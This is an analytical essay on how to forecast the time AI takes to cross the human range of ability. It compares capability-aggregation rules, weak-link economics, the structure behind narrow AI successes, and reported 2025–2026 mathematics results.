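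In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky set themselves a test by forecasting whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Progress had been faster than Christiano expected, but two rival companies had reached the same result. Epoch AI cautions that the contest was a poor measure of progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

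## General capability as an aggregate of many domains

An AI that wins a gold medal in mathematics may still be unable to fold a shirt. To estimate how long AI takes to cross the human range in general, a forecaster first has to decide how to combine its levels in many domains into one. That choice can change the estimate from decades to a few years, even among forecasters who agree on the crossing time in each domain.

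### Three aggregation rules

Suppose that general capability covers n domains, and let xᵢ be AI's level in domain i, where 0 is a beginner and 1 is the best human. An AI beyond the best human has a level above 1. Assume that the level stays at 0 until AI reaches beginner standard, and that AI never gets worse at anything. An aggregation rule turns these n numbers into one general level. Three simple rules are:

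- **Capped average:** (1/n) Σ min(xᵢ, 1). Progress beyond the best human in a domain adds nothing.
- **Uncapped average:** (1/n) Σ xᵢ. Superhuman levels in some domains can make up for low levels in others.
- **Weakest domain:** min(x₁, …, xₙ). AI is only as good in general as it is at its worst domain.

*A Definition of AGI* uses a capped average of ten equally weighted mental abilities, although its cap is the level of a well-educated adult rather than the best human. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, come close to the weakest-domain rule because they treat the "floor" of a system's abilities as its level of general intelligence. The uncapped average suits someone who thinks great strengths can compensate for weaknesses. A reviewer of Davidson's takeoff report mentions this possibility in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer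 questions*, noting that people make up for being slower than cheetahs and falcons by being clever.

The uncapped average depends too much on the units chosen for each domain. Chess ratings continue past Kasparov's, so we can give the best program of 2020 a level of about 1.3. But if we measure arithmetic by speed, a cheap calculator has a level in the thousands, which would raise the average of a hundred domains far above 1 even if AI were useless at the other 99.

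### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with three domains, AI crosses the human range in A from 1960 to 2000, in B from 1990 to 2010, and in C from 2015 to 2020. AI improves at a constant rate in each domain, even after it passes the best human.

| Year | A | B | C | Capped average | Uncapped average | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
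| 2000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2015 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Mid-2016 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

The general crossing takes 60 years under the capped average, from 1960 to 2020, but only five years under the weakest-domain rule, because the general level stays at 0 until AI reaches beginner level in C.

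The uncapped average reaches 1 in mid-2016. The three levels add up to 2.625 at the start of 2015, and they must add up to 3 for the average to be 1. Their sum rises by 1/40 + 1/20 + 1/5 = 0.275 a year, so the remaining 0.375 takes about 1.36 years. At that point AI is only about 27% of the way through the human range in C. Whether we should call such a system equal to the best humans depends on whether anyone needs it to do C.

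The capped average also rises very unevenly over the 60-year crossing. It takes 30 years to rise by its first quarter, doesn't move between 2010 and 2015, and gains its last third in five years, so it would look fast to someone who saw only that final stretch.

### Two bounds

This doesn't depend much on the dates in the example. Let sᵢ be the year AI starts to cross domain i and fᵢ the year it finishes.

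The capped average rises above 0 as soon as AI starts on any domain, and it reaches 1 only when AI has finished all of them. Under this average, the general crossing therefore takes max fᵢ − min sᵢ years. Every narrow crossing falls within that period, so the general crossing takes at least as long as the longest narrow one. It can take much longer, because it also includes any gaps between the narrow crossings.

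The weakest-domain level leaves 0 once AI has started on every domain and reaches 1 once AI has finished every domain, so the general crossing takes max fᵢ − max sᵢ years. This time lies between the shortest and the longest narrow crossing times. The crossing in the domain that AI finishes last takes at least as long as the general crossing, because the two end together and the narrow one starts no later. The crossing in the domain that AI starts last takes no longer than the general crossing, because the two start together and the narrow one ends no later.

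We can prove less about the uncapped average. It can't reach 1 until AI has finished at least one domain, so the general crossing takes at least as long as the shortest narrow one. But if AI improves very quickly in one domain and keeps improving after finishing it, the average can reach 1 long before AI has finished the slowest domain.

Subtracting one formula from the other cancels the narrow crossing times and leaves max sᵢ − min sᵢ. The capped average and the weakest-domain rule therefore differ by the spread of the starting dates, which is 55 years in the example.

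The starting dates can therefore matter more than how fast AI crosses any domain. If AI had crossed all three domains twice as fast but had started on them in the same years, the capped average would take 57.5 years instead of 60. If AI had instead crossed the domains at the original speeds but had started on all of them in 2015, both rules would give 40 years, the crossing time of A. Under the weakest-domain rule, that is eight times as long as the original general crossing, though no narrow crossing time has changed.

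The historical record shows the same pattern. AI Impacts dated the crossings for draughts, chess, Go, StarCraft and ImageNet, which individually took between three and 49 years. The draughts crossing started first, in about 1956, the ImageNet crossing started last, in 2012, and the StarCraft crossing finished last, in 2018. If general capability consisted of only these five domains, its crossing would have taken about 62 years under the capped average (1956 to 2018) and six under the weakest-domain rule (2012 to 2018).

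Grace's premise that combining gradual skills won't produce a much more rapid general change therefore holds under the capped average. Under the weakest-domain rule, the general crossing is still no faster than the fastest skill's, but it can be several times faster than most skills' crossings.

The bounds require the top of the general range to be 1. To reach 1, AI must match the best human in every domain, which no single person does. If we instead compare AI with the best all-round person, whose capped average might be 0.5, the first bound can fail. For example, if AI starts on two domains at the same time, and one takes a year and the other a century, AI would pass this person within a year. Forecasters who use the bounds should say which comparison they are making.

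### Moravec's landscape

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, offered an explanation for why the starting dates are so spread out. He compared computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

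The heights come from a difference between people and computers. People are good at tasks that long mattered for survival and bad at tasks far removed from it. A computer can run any program, so in Moravec's view its potential extends evenly across all tasks. This is why a task that people find hard, such as long multiplication, can be easy for a machine and so lie on low ground.

Moravec gave each task only one height, but working out crossing times requires two: the height at which the water reaches a beginner and the height at which it covers the best human. If the water rises steadily, the beginner's height determines when the crossing starts, and the distance between the two heights determines how long it takes. A task can therefore have a very short crossing and still be among the last to go under, if its two heights are close together and both very high.

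The reviewer of Davidson's report draws a similar map, where a region's area is the size of the market for that work and its altitude is how hard the work is for AI compared with people who can make a living at it. The reviewer thinks the highest altitude minus the lowest is what matters for takeoff, and a later section measures this difference in training compute. The reviewer doubts that the range of human ability within one domain is relevant at all. In Go, that range is too large, since only the very best players earn a living from the game and the rest of the range has little economic importance. The range within a domain can also be far too small, because it leaves out differences in difficulty between domains.

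This objection seems right about the capped average, where the longest narrow crossing time gives only a minimum for the general one. It is too strong for the weakest-domain rule. If the hardest domain is the last that AI both starts and finishes crossing, the general crossing time equals the crossing time of that domain. Nobody can measure that time yet, because AI hasn't crossed the domain.

The computing power available to researchers also doesn't grow at the same rate in every domain. Moravec reported that most AI researchers had around a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, with little change, while chess programmers got time on the largest machines because companies wanted the publicity. Computers therefore became good at chess earlier than its difficulty alone would suggest. Domains start to progress at different times partly because some problems get more funding than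 others.

More recent evidence suggests that AI performance is fairly even across some kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. Across all the models, graders thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits. The figure ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. For the leading models, the success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

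Mertens and colleagues' "rising tide", however, is different from Moravec's flood. It means that models improve on short and long tasks together, instead of suddenly becoming able to do tasks of a certain length. Their chance of success was only about seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. The study also makes progress look more even across kinds of work than it is, because it left out purely physical tasks and kept only those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. This excluded most of Moravec's peaks, the tasks that are hardest for computers. Within text-based work, though, the starting dates are plausibly close together, in which case the choice of aggregation rule makes much less difference.

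### Weak links

Economists have their own version of the weakest-domain rule. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which production requires many tasks and calculate total output Y from the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. Total output then can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, called a weak link, even if machines supply infinite amounts of everything else.

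With σ = ½, the formula becomes Y = 1/(Σ 1/Yᵢ). If there are two tasks and each has an output of 10, the total is 5. Making one task a thousand times as productive raises the total only to 9.99, while doubling the output of both raises it to 10. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that people's desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

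Research also has weak links. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical scientist whose work consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summaries, someone still has to do the pipetting before the next paper can be written. This suggests that the pace of a takeoff driven by AI research would depend on the part of the work AI does worst, rather than on how well it does the rest.

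People usually cite weak links as a reason to expect slow change, but in the worked example the weakest-domain rule gave the shortest general crossing. These are consistent because the last unfinished task holds the total down for a long time, and the total is free to rise once AI masters it. Simulations by Jones and Tonetti show this pattern. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The model can't establish that incomes will be infinite, but it shows that several decades of slow growth can end in a sudden acceleration.

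In an economy, people can do whatever machines can't, so one missing skill never reduces output to zero, but an AI working alone has nobody to fill the gap. The weakest-domain rule is therefore a better description of an AI that has to replace people entirely than of one that works beside them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes a fixed set of tasks, and attributes much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the post discusses from Jones and Tonetti's paper. Their model does allow for new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with a satellite-guided tractor instead of by hand or with an ox, but the soil always needs tilling. If AI lets firms reorganise production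 so that they no longer need a difficult task, that task stops being a weak link even if AI never learns to do it.

The starting dates depend partly on how general-purpose AI is. If each task needs its own machine, the last weak link may remain for decades, but if one system learns most of the remaining tasks at about the same time, the weak links disappear together.

### Scores for actual models

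Researchers have applied several of these rules to the same AI models. *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but like GPT-4 it gets zero for storing new long-term memories. The capped average therefore more than doubled in two years, while the score in the weakest domain stayed at zero.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to averaging the scores of such a system. An AI with 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory still earns nine points out of 100 for its speed, even though something that can't retain new information may not be generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* concedes much of this. It warns that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and recommends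 publishing all ten scores along with the total. It also describes how developers compensate for the missing memory by giving models a very large working memory. The average would be less misleading if this worked well enough, but the paper argues that it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the average to the weakest domain by using a family of rules called generalised means:

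M = ((1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Weak domains count for more as p falls, and the result approaches the score of the weakest domain as p goes to minus infinity. The economists' formula is the same apart from a constant factor, with p = (σ−1)/σ. Fourati scores GPT-5 at 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean.

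GPT-5's 16% depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make it zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, but a number a thousand times smaller would have given GPT-5 about 8%. The geometric mean can also make a modest advance in one weak domain look like a large gain in general intelligence. Fourati simulates raising GPT-5's memory score from 0% to 30% with nothing else changed, which adds three points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 16% to around 55%.

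Fourati recommends averaging the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Crossing times do not require this averaging. If we cap each level at 1, the total reaches 1 when AI finishes the last domain, whatever the value of p. The total rises above 0 when AI starts on the first domain if p is above 0, but only when AI starts on the last domain if p is 0 or below, because a single zero then makes the total zero. The whole family of rules therefore gives only two crossing times, which in the worked example are 60 years for p above 0 and five years otherwise. Within each of these two groups, the value of p affects only the path between the start and end dates.

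The weakest-domain level can also rise faster than the average across domains. Morris and colleagues compare two Google models with people on a mathematics contest and a visual reasoning test, measuring each result in standard deviations from the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored above it on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. The mean of the two scores rose by 0.9, while the lower score rose by 1.5. Two tests are too few to show a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate their method. The numbers do show that the weakest-domain level can climb quickly when a developer fixes a model's worst weakness.

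### Whether any aggregate is meaningful

All this assumes that there is a general level to measure, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They criticise what they call the linear model, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked on one scale and AI moves up it from narrow to human-level to superhuman. In their nonlinear model, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They see no principled way to list all these goals and environments and decide how much each should count.

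They invite the reader to try dividing all thinking into types of task, giving each type a weight, testing a system on everything and combining the results, perhaps with a formula that penalizes serious weaknesses. If this procedure, Model X, gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y that is about as plausible will always give a very different number. Choosing the tasks people are good at only hides the problem, since people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

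Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider counts chatbots such as ChatGPT among them. To match a normal person exactly, such a system would have to get worse at the things it does best. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. In the worked example, AI in mid-2016 is a savant system, well past the best human at A and B but less than a third of the way through the human range in C.

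Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general capability has no well-defined endpoint, and so no overall human level that a savant system must pass through on the way. They reject the comparison with a hiker, who must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit whatever path she takes. If they are right, the question of how long AI takes to cross the general human range has no single answer.

But much of this criticism does not affect the bounds. The capped average still rises above 0 when the first domain starts and reaches 1 when the last one finishes, whatever weights the domains have, as long as each is above zero. The weakest-domain rule uses no weights. Model X and Model Y may give different values for a system's intelligence in 2005 and still give the same crossing time of 60 years. Under any sensible rule, a system that has got better in every domain also counts as having improved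 overall.

The weights matter again if the forecaster measures from an intermediate level. With equal weights, the capped average in the example takes four and a half years to go from 0.7 to 1. If A and B each count for 45% and C for 10%, it takes about 19 years. Most definitions of takeoff start from a point inside the human range, so this seriously limits the reply.

The choice of domains matters even more, because the formulas depend only on the earliest and latest dates. If we add a fourth domain that AI crosses from 2018 to 2048, the general crossing lengthens from 60 to 88 years under the capped average and from 5 to 30 years under the weakest-domain rule. Someone could probably get the answer they wanted by choosing which domains to include.

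The best way to defend a list of domains is to base it on the purpose of the forecast. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest mental abilities for tracking progress toward AGI, practical skills for people choosing a model, and economic effects for policymakers. Burnell and colleagues keep ten mental faculties separate, so readers can combine them using whichever rule suits their question. How much information is lost by combining them depends on how closely the scores rise and fall together, which a later section discusses.

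Forecasting takeoff may require tracking only a few domains. Morris and colleagues note that unusual strength in coding and the other skills of AI research could lead AI to improve itself, and that AI with such strengths could transform society long before its weakest skills reach human level. A forecaster worried about takeoff needs to estimate when AI will reach human level in each skill that AI research requires. AI could reach that level in all of them before it can do simple physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

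## Domain-specific structure behind narrow successes

A Go program can practise by playing millions of games inside a computer. A robot learning to fold shirts has to practise on real shirts, which is slow, or on simulated ones, which don't behave quite like cloth. Some sceptics think differences like this explain why AI mastered certain narrow domains so quickly, and why that speed won't carry over to most other work.

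### Six helpful features

Once researchers had a suitable method, six features made narrow domains quick to master. Few domains have all six.

| Feature | Success that relied on it | Task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Chess: programmers could give Deep Blue every rule of the game | Negotiating a business deal, where either side can change what is on offer |
| Perfect, cheap simulator | Go: AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games in three days | Finding out whether a diet is healthy, which takes years of following real people |
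| Self-play | Chess: AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength | Caring for a patient, who is not an opponent |
| Clear score | Atari video games: the points appear on the screen | Advising someone on an ethical dilemma |
| Few legal actions | Atari video games: the joystick has eight directions and a fire button | Running a café |
| Plentiful labelled data | ImageNet: over a million photographs came with the right category attached | Recognising a disease that only a few hundred people have |

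Most of these features make trial and error easier. A program that has the rules can work out where a move leads without playing it, and a simulator lets it do this millions of times. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games from becoming too easy or too hard. A clear score shows which attempts worked, and a small set of legal actions contains fewer bad ones to rule out. Labelled data makes much of the trial and error unnecessary because people have already supplied the right answers.

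The sceptics' argument has two premises:

1. AI mastered these domains quickly because of their structure.
2. Most valuable tasks lack that structure.

They conclude that AI won't master most valuable tasks as quickly. This follows only if nothing else, such as knowledge a model picked up from text or other tasks, can replace the missing structure.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a detailed case for the first premise in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Silver and colleagues had written that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus replied that its programmers had built in the rules, the layout of the board and the procedure for searching possible moves. They chose convolutional network layers, which recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. They also added a sampling method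 that exploits the symmetry of Go, where a position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection. DeepMind left this method out when AlphaZero played chess, which lacks the symmetry, and Marcus assumed that people had used their knowledge of the games to make that choice.

DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had much less built in. It started with the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules and no tree search. Marcus inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed its strength at Go partly to its extra structure. That inference depends on the Atari program being unable to master Go unaltered, which Marcus thought likely but could not show. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the program on Go and not reported the failure.

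Different games also needed different structure. Tree search would have added little to the Atari games, which mostly reward short-term tactics, and the poker program DeepStack needed yet another design. Marcus expected AlphaZero's methods to work on two-player games without chance or hidden information, and to work less well on tasks further from those, such as the board game Diplomacy, which requires players to form coalitions, or charades, which requires acting. He also thought AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size, or to lose on purpose. People can pick up a new game's rules quickly, and the AI researcher François Chollet later made this ability central to his definition of intelligence.

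Go's structure helps explain why AlphaGo Zero could learn the game in three days, but not why programs had needed over 30 years to cross the range of human skill, because the rules, the perfect simulator and the clear winner were the same throughout. Chess had nearly every feature in the table and took about 49 years, while ImageNet had fewer and took three. Even allowing for the narrower range of skill that the ImageNet figure covers, the number of helpful features in a domain does not predict its crossing time. The features help only when researchers have a method and enough computing power to exploit them.

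This weakens the first premise as a claim about calendar time, but it gives little support to people who expect a fast general crossing. If chess took half a century despite its advantages, a task without them could take even longer.

### The first-step fallacy

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether success in a narrow domain is progress toward general AI. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement to a program brings general AI closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought common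 sense was the obstacle that people kept failing to foresee.

Mitchell also supports the second premise. People underestimate the complexity of things they do without much thought, such as walking down a crowded pavement or holding a conversation. In 2016, *Business Insider* forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and several car makers had set the same year as their target, but none of them met it. Companies have since put driverless taxis on the streets of several cities, but years later than forecast.

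She also warns that clear scores can mislead. Researchers name tests after the ability they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension, and by 2021 programs had beaten the human scores on several of them. But programs can score well on many such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without learning the skill, so AI can appear to have mastered a domain when it has not.

The first-step fallacy is a real mistake in reasoning, because success at one task does not guarantee success at a harder one. But avoiding the mistake doesn't tell us which advances will contribute to more general AI. Mitchell cites three systems that people had hailed as steps toward something larger: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Today's general-purpose models owe little to the first two, but OpenAI developed its current models by extending GPT-3's basic design.

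### Giving other tasks the structure of a game

A common reply to Marcus is that AI has needed less built-in structure over time. DeepMind removed the human games from AlphaGo, and then the features specific to Go. Its later program MuZero learned to play without being given the rules, though it kept the tree search. Marcus admired this approach but pointed out that a small set of built-in parts that is enough for one category of task may not be enough for others.

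Developers can also add the missing structure to a task. Since 2024 they have done this on a large scale by training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a solution, a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code, and training makes successful solutions more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective, which amounts to maximising

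E[verify(y, y*)] − β KL(π, π₀)

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the correct one, and verify(y, y*) is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The second term, with strength β, penalizes the trained model π for drifting too far from its starting model, π₀. The guide lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. In this training, a correct proof and a win at Go both earn a reward of 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason such training became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

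In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei turns this into a general rule: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. The diet in the table takes far longer than seconds to check. Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests in advance. Wei expects AI to become much better at checkable tasks than at others.

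Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But Wei also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed any of the first four conditions. Solved benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, and they provide little evidence of how AI does on such tasks.

### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

Mathematics is a good test of both the sceptics' argument and the replies. FrontierMath is a set of problems written by expert mathematicians. Each problem typically takes a researcher several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer marks the answer right or wrong.

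In July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI has not published (97.6%).

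Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, even a perfect model could have scored only 62% before the corrections. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the earlier version. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI could not access and 25% on those it could, so prior access is unlikely to explain its result. Neither issue comes close to explaining the rise from 6% to 98%.

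AI was also proving theorems that nobody had been able to prove, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

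According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it within a day, and it passed.

### Generality or cheap checking

Research mathematics lacks several features that helped AI at games. There is no opponent to play against, and the number of possible next steps in a proof is enormous. Labelled data is also scarce. Williams reckons that Alpöge's proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. The Riemann hypothesis also had no known solution to compare against. Lean does supply known rules and a clear score. AI therefore succeeded with much less structure than AlphaGo Zero had, but it could still check proofs with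 little effort.

However, easy checking alone is not enough for AI systems to succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on settling 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A computer can check these proofs as easily as any others, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the problems and the small budget.

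Claude did much worse at the mathematical work that is hard to check. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contain new ideas they could use elsewhere. Williams reports that this one is too long and rough to tell yet whether it does. A single proof of this size is an extreme case, and perhaps nobody could have explained it well. But the result is what we would expect from Wei's rule, because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but cannot measure whether it is illuminating.

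Commentators drew different conclusions from the proof. Yudkowsky, whom Williams quotes, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks this could be right, but that AI might equally solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famous move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. People who doubt that the proof signals broader capability could accept that comparison, since AlphaGo's skill never extended beyond Go.

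Claude and GPT-6 Astra are much broader than AlphaGo, but skill at mathematics doesn't automatically put a model ahead elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found the two models level on its general index. Computers can check much of the work in software engineering, as they can in mathematics, so these gaps probably reflect each company's priorities more than how easy the work is to check.

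### Work that is hard to check

Two experiments tested more directly whether training on checkable answers helps with other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. Whether they carried over seemed to depend on the training method. The researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, while another received a reward for each correct final answer. On four tests of other skills, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with rewards but fell to 21.1% with imitation.

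Those four tests also have answer keys. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with rewards for correct answers. Another was trained on open-ended requests, with rewards from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people will prefer.

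| Test | Before training | Rewards for correct mathematics | Rewards for preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved programming as much as the other method did, but produced less than half of its gain in conversation. This supports the sceptics, because the skills that developers can check most easily transferred only partly to a task they can't check. The mathematics scores support the other side, because the copy that practised open-ended requests improved almost as much without ever seeing a correct answer. Easily checked answers were therefore not essential even in mathematics, although training on them helped slightly more on the hardest competition problems. Both findings come from small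 models and short training runs, and another AI model judged the conversations, so the results may not hold for the largest models or when people do the judging.

Developers are also trying to make more work checkable. One method is to give an AI grader a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain, instead of asking for an overall verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics have produced consistent gains in medical reasoning and in answering scientific questions.

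Suppose AI soon improves at hard-to-check work as fast as it did at mathematics. If there is still no easy way to check the results, this would cast doubt on the first premise, because the speed did not depend on that structure. If the improvement came from developers finding ways to check the work, it would instead cast doubt on the second premise, because most valuable tasks only lacked the structure until someone added it. Slow progress on such work while mathematics advanced quickly would support the sceptics.

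Few benchmarks can yet settle whether the speed of AI progress in narrow domains predicts the pace of general capability. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers short, text-only, easily graded tests obsolete and suggests giving up at least one of those features. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* mentions two messier tests. In the Remote Labor Index, people grade AI's work on real freelance projects against human work, and at Andon Café, an AI agent runs a real café.

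The best comparison so far may be the study by Mertens and colleagues, in which the leading models' success rate on varied text-based tasks of about an hour and a half rose by ten percentage points between spring 2024 and summer 2025. Over roughly the same period, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI went from struggling with high-school mathematics to solving problems meant for top experts. Some of this apparent difference in speed could come from the differences between the tests. If a test's problems are all about equally hard, AI can go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them in a year. Scores on a mix of easy and hard tasks rise more slowly, even if AI is improving just as fast.

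## Skill at a task versus the ability to learn new tasks

A crossing time shows when AI became good at a task, but not how much help it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. Such a system may be no better than before at learning anything else. He therefore proposed judging AI by how efficiently it learns new tasks, and designed a test for this.

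### How developers buy skill

Deep Blue is an example of skill that comes from built-in knowledge. Unlimited practice can also produce skill, which Chollet illustrates with a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, with a good action for each, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. Storing more would improve its play without making it better at handling situations unlike those it has seen.

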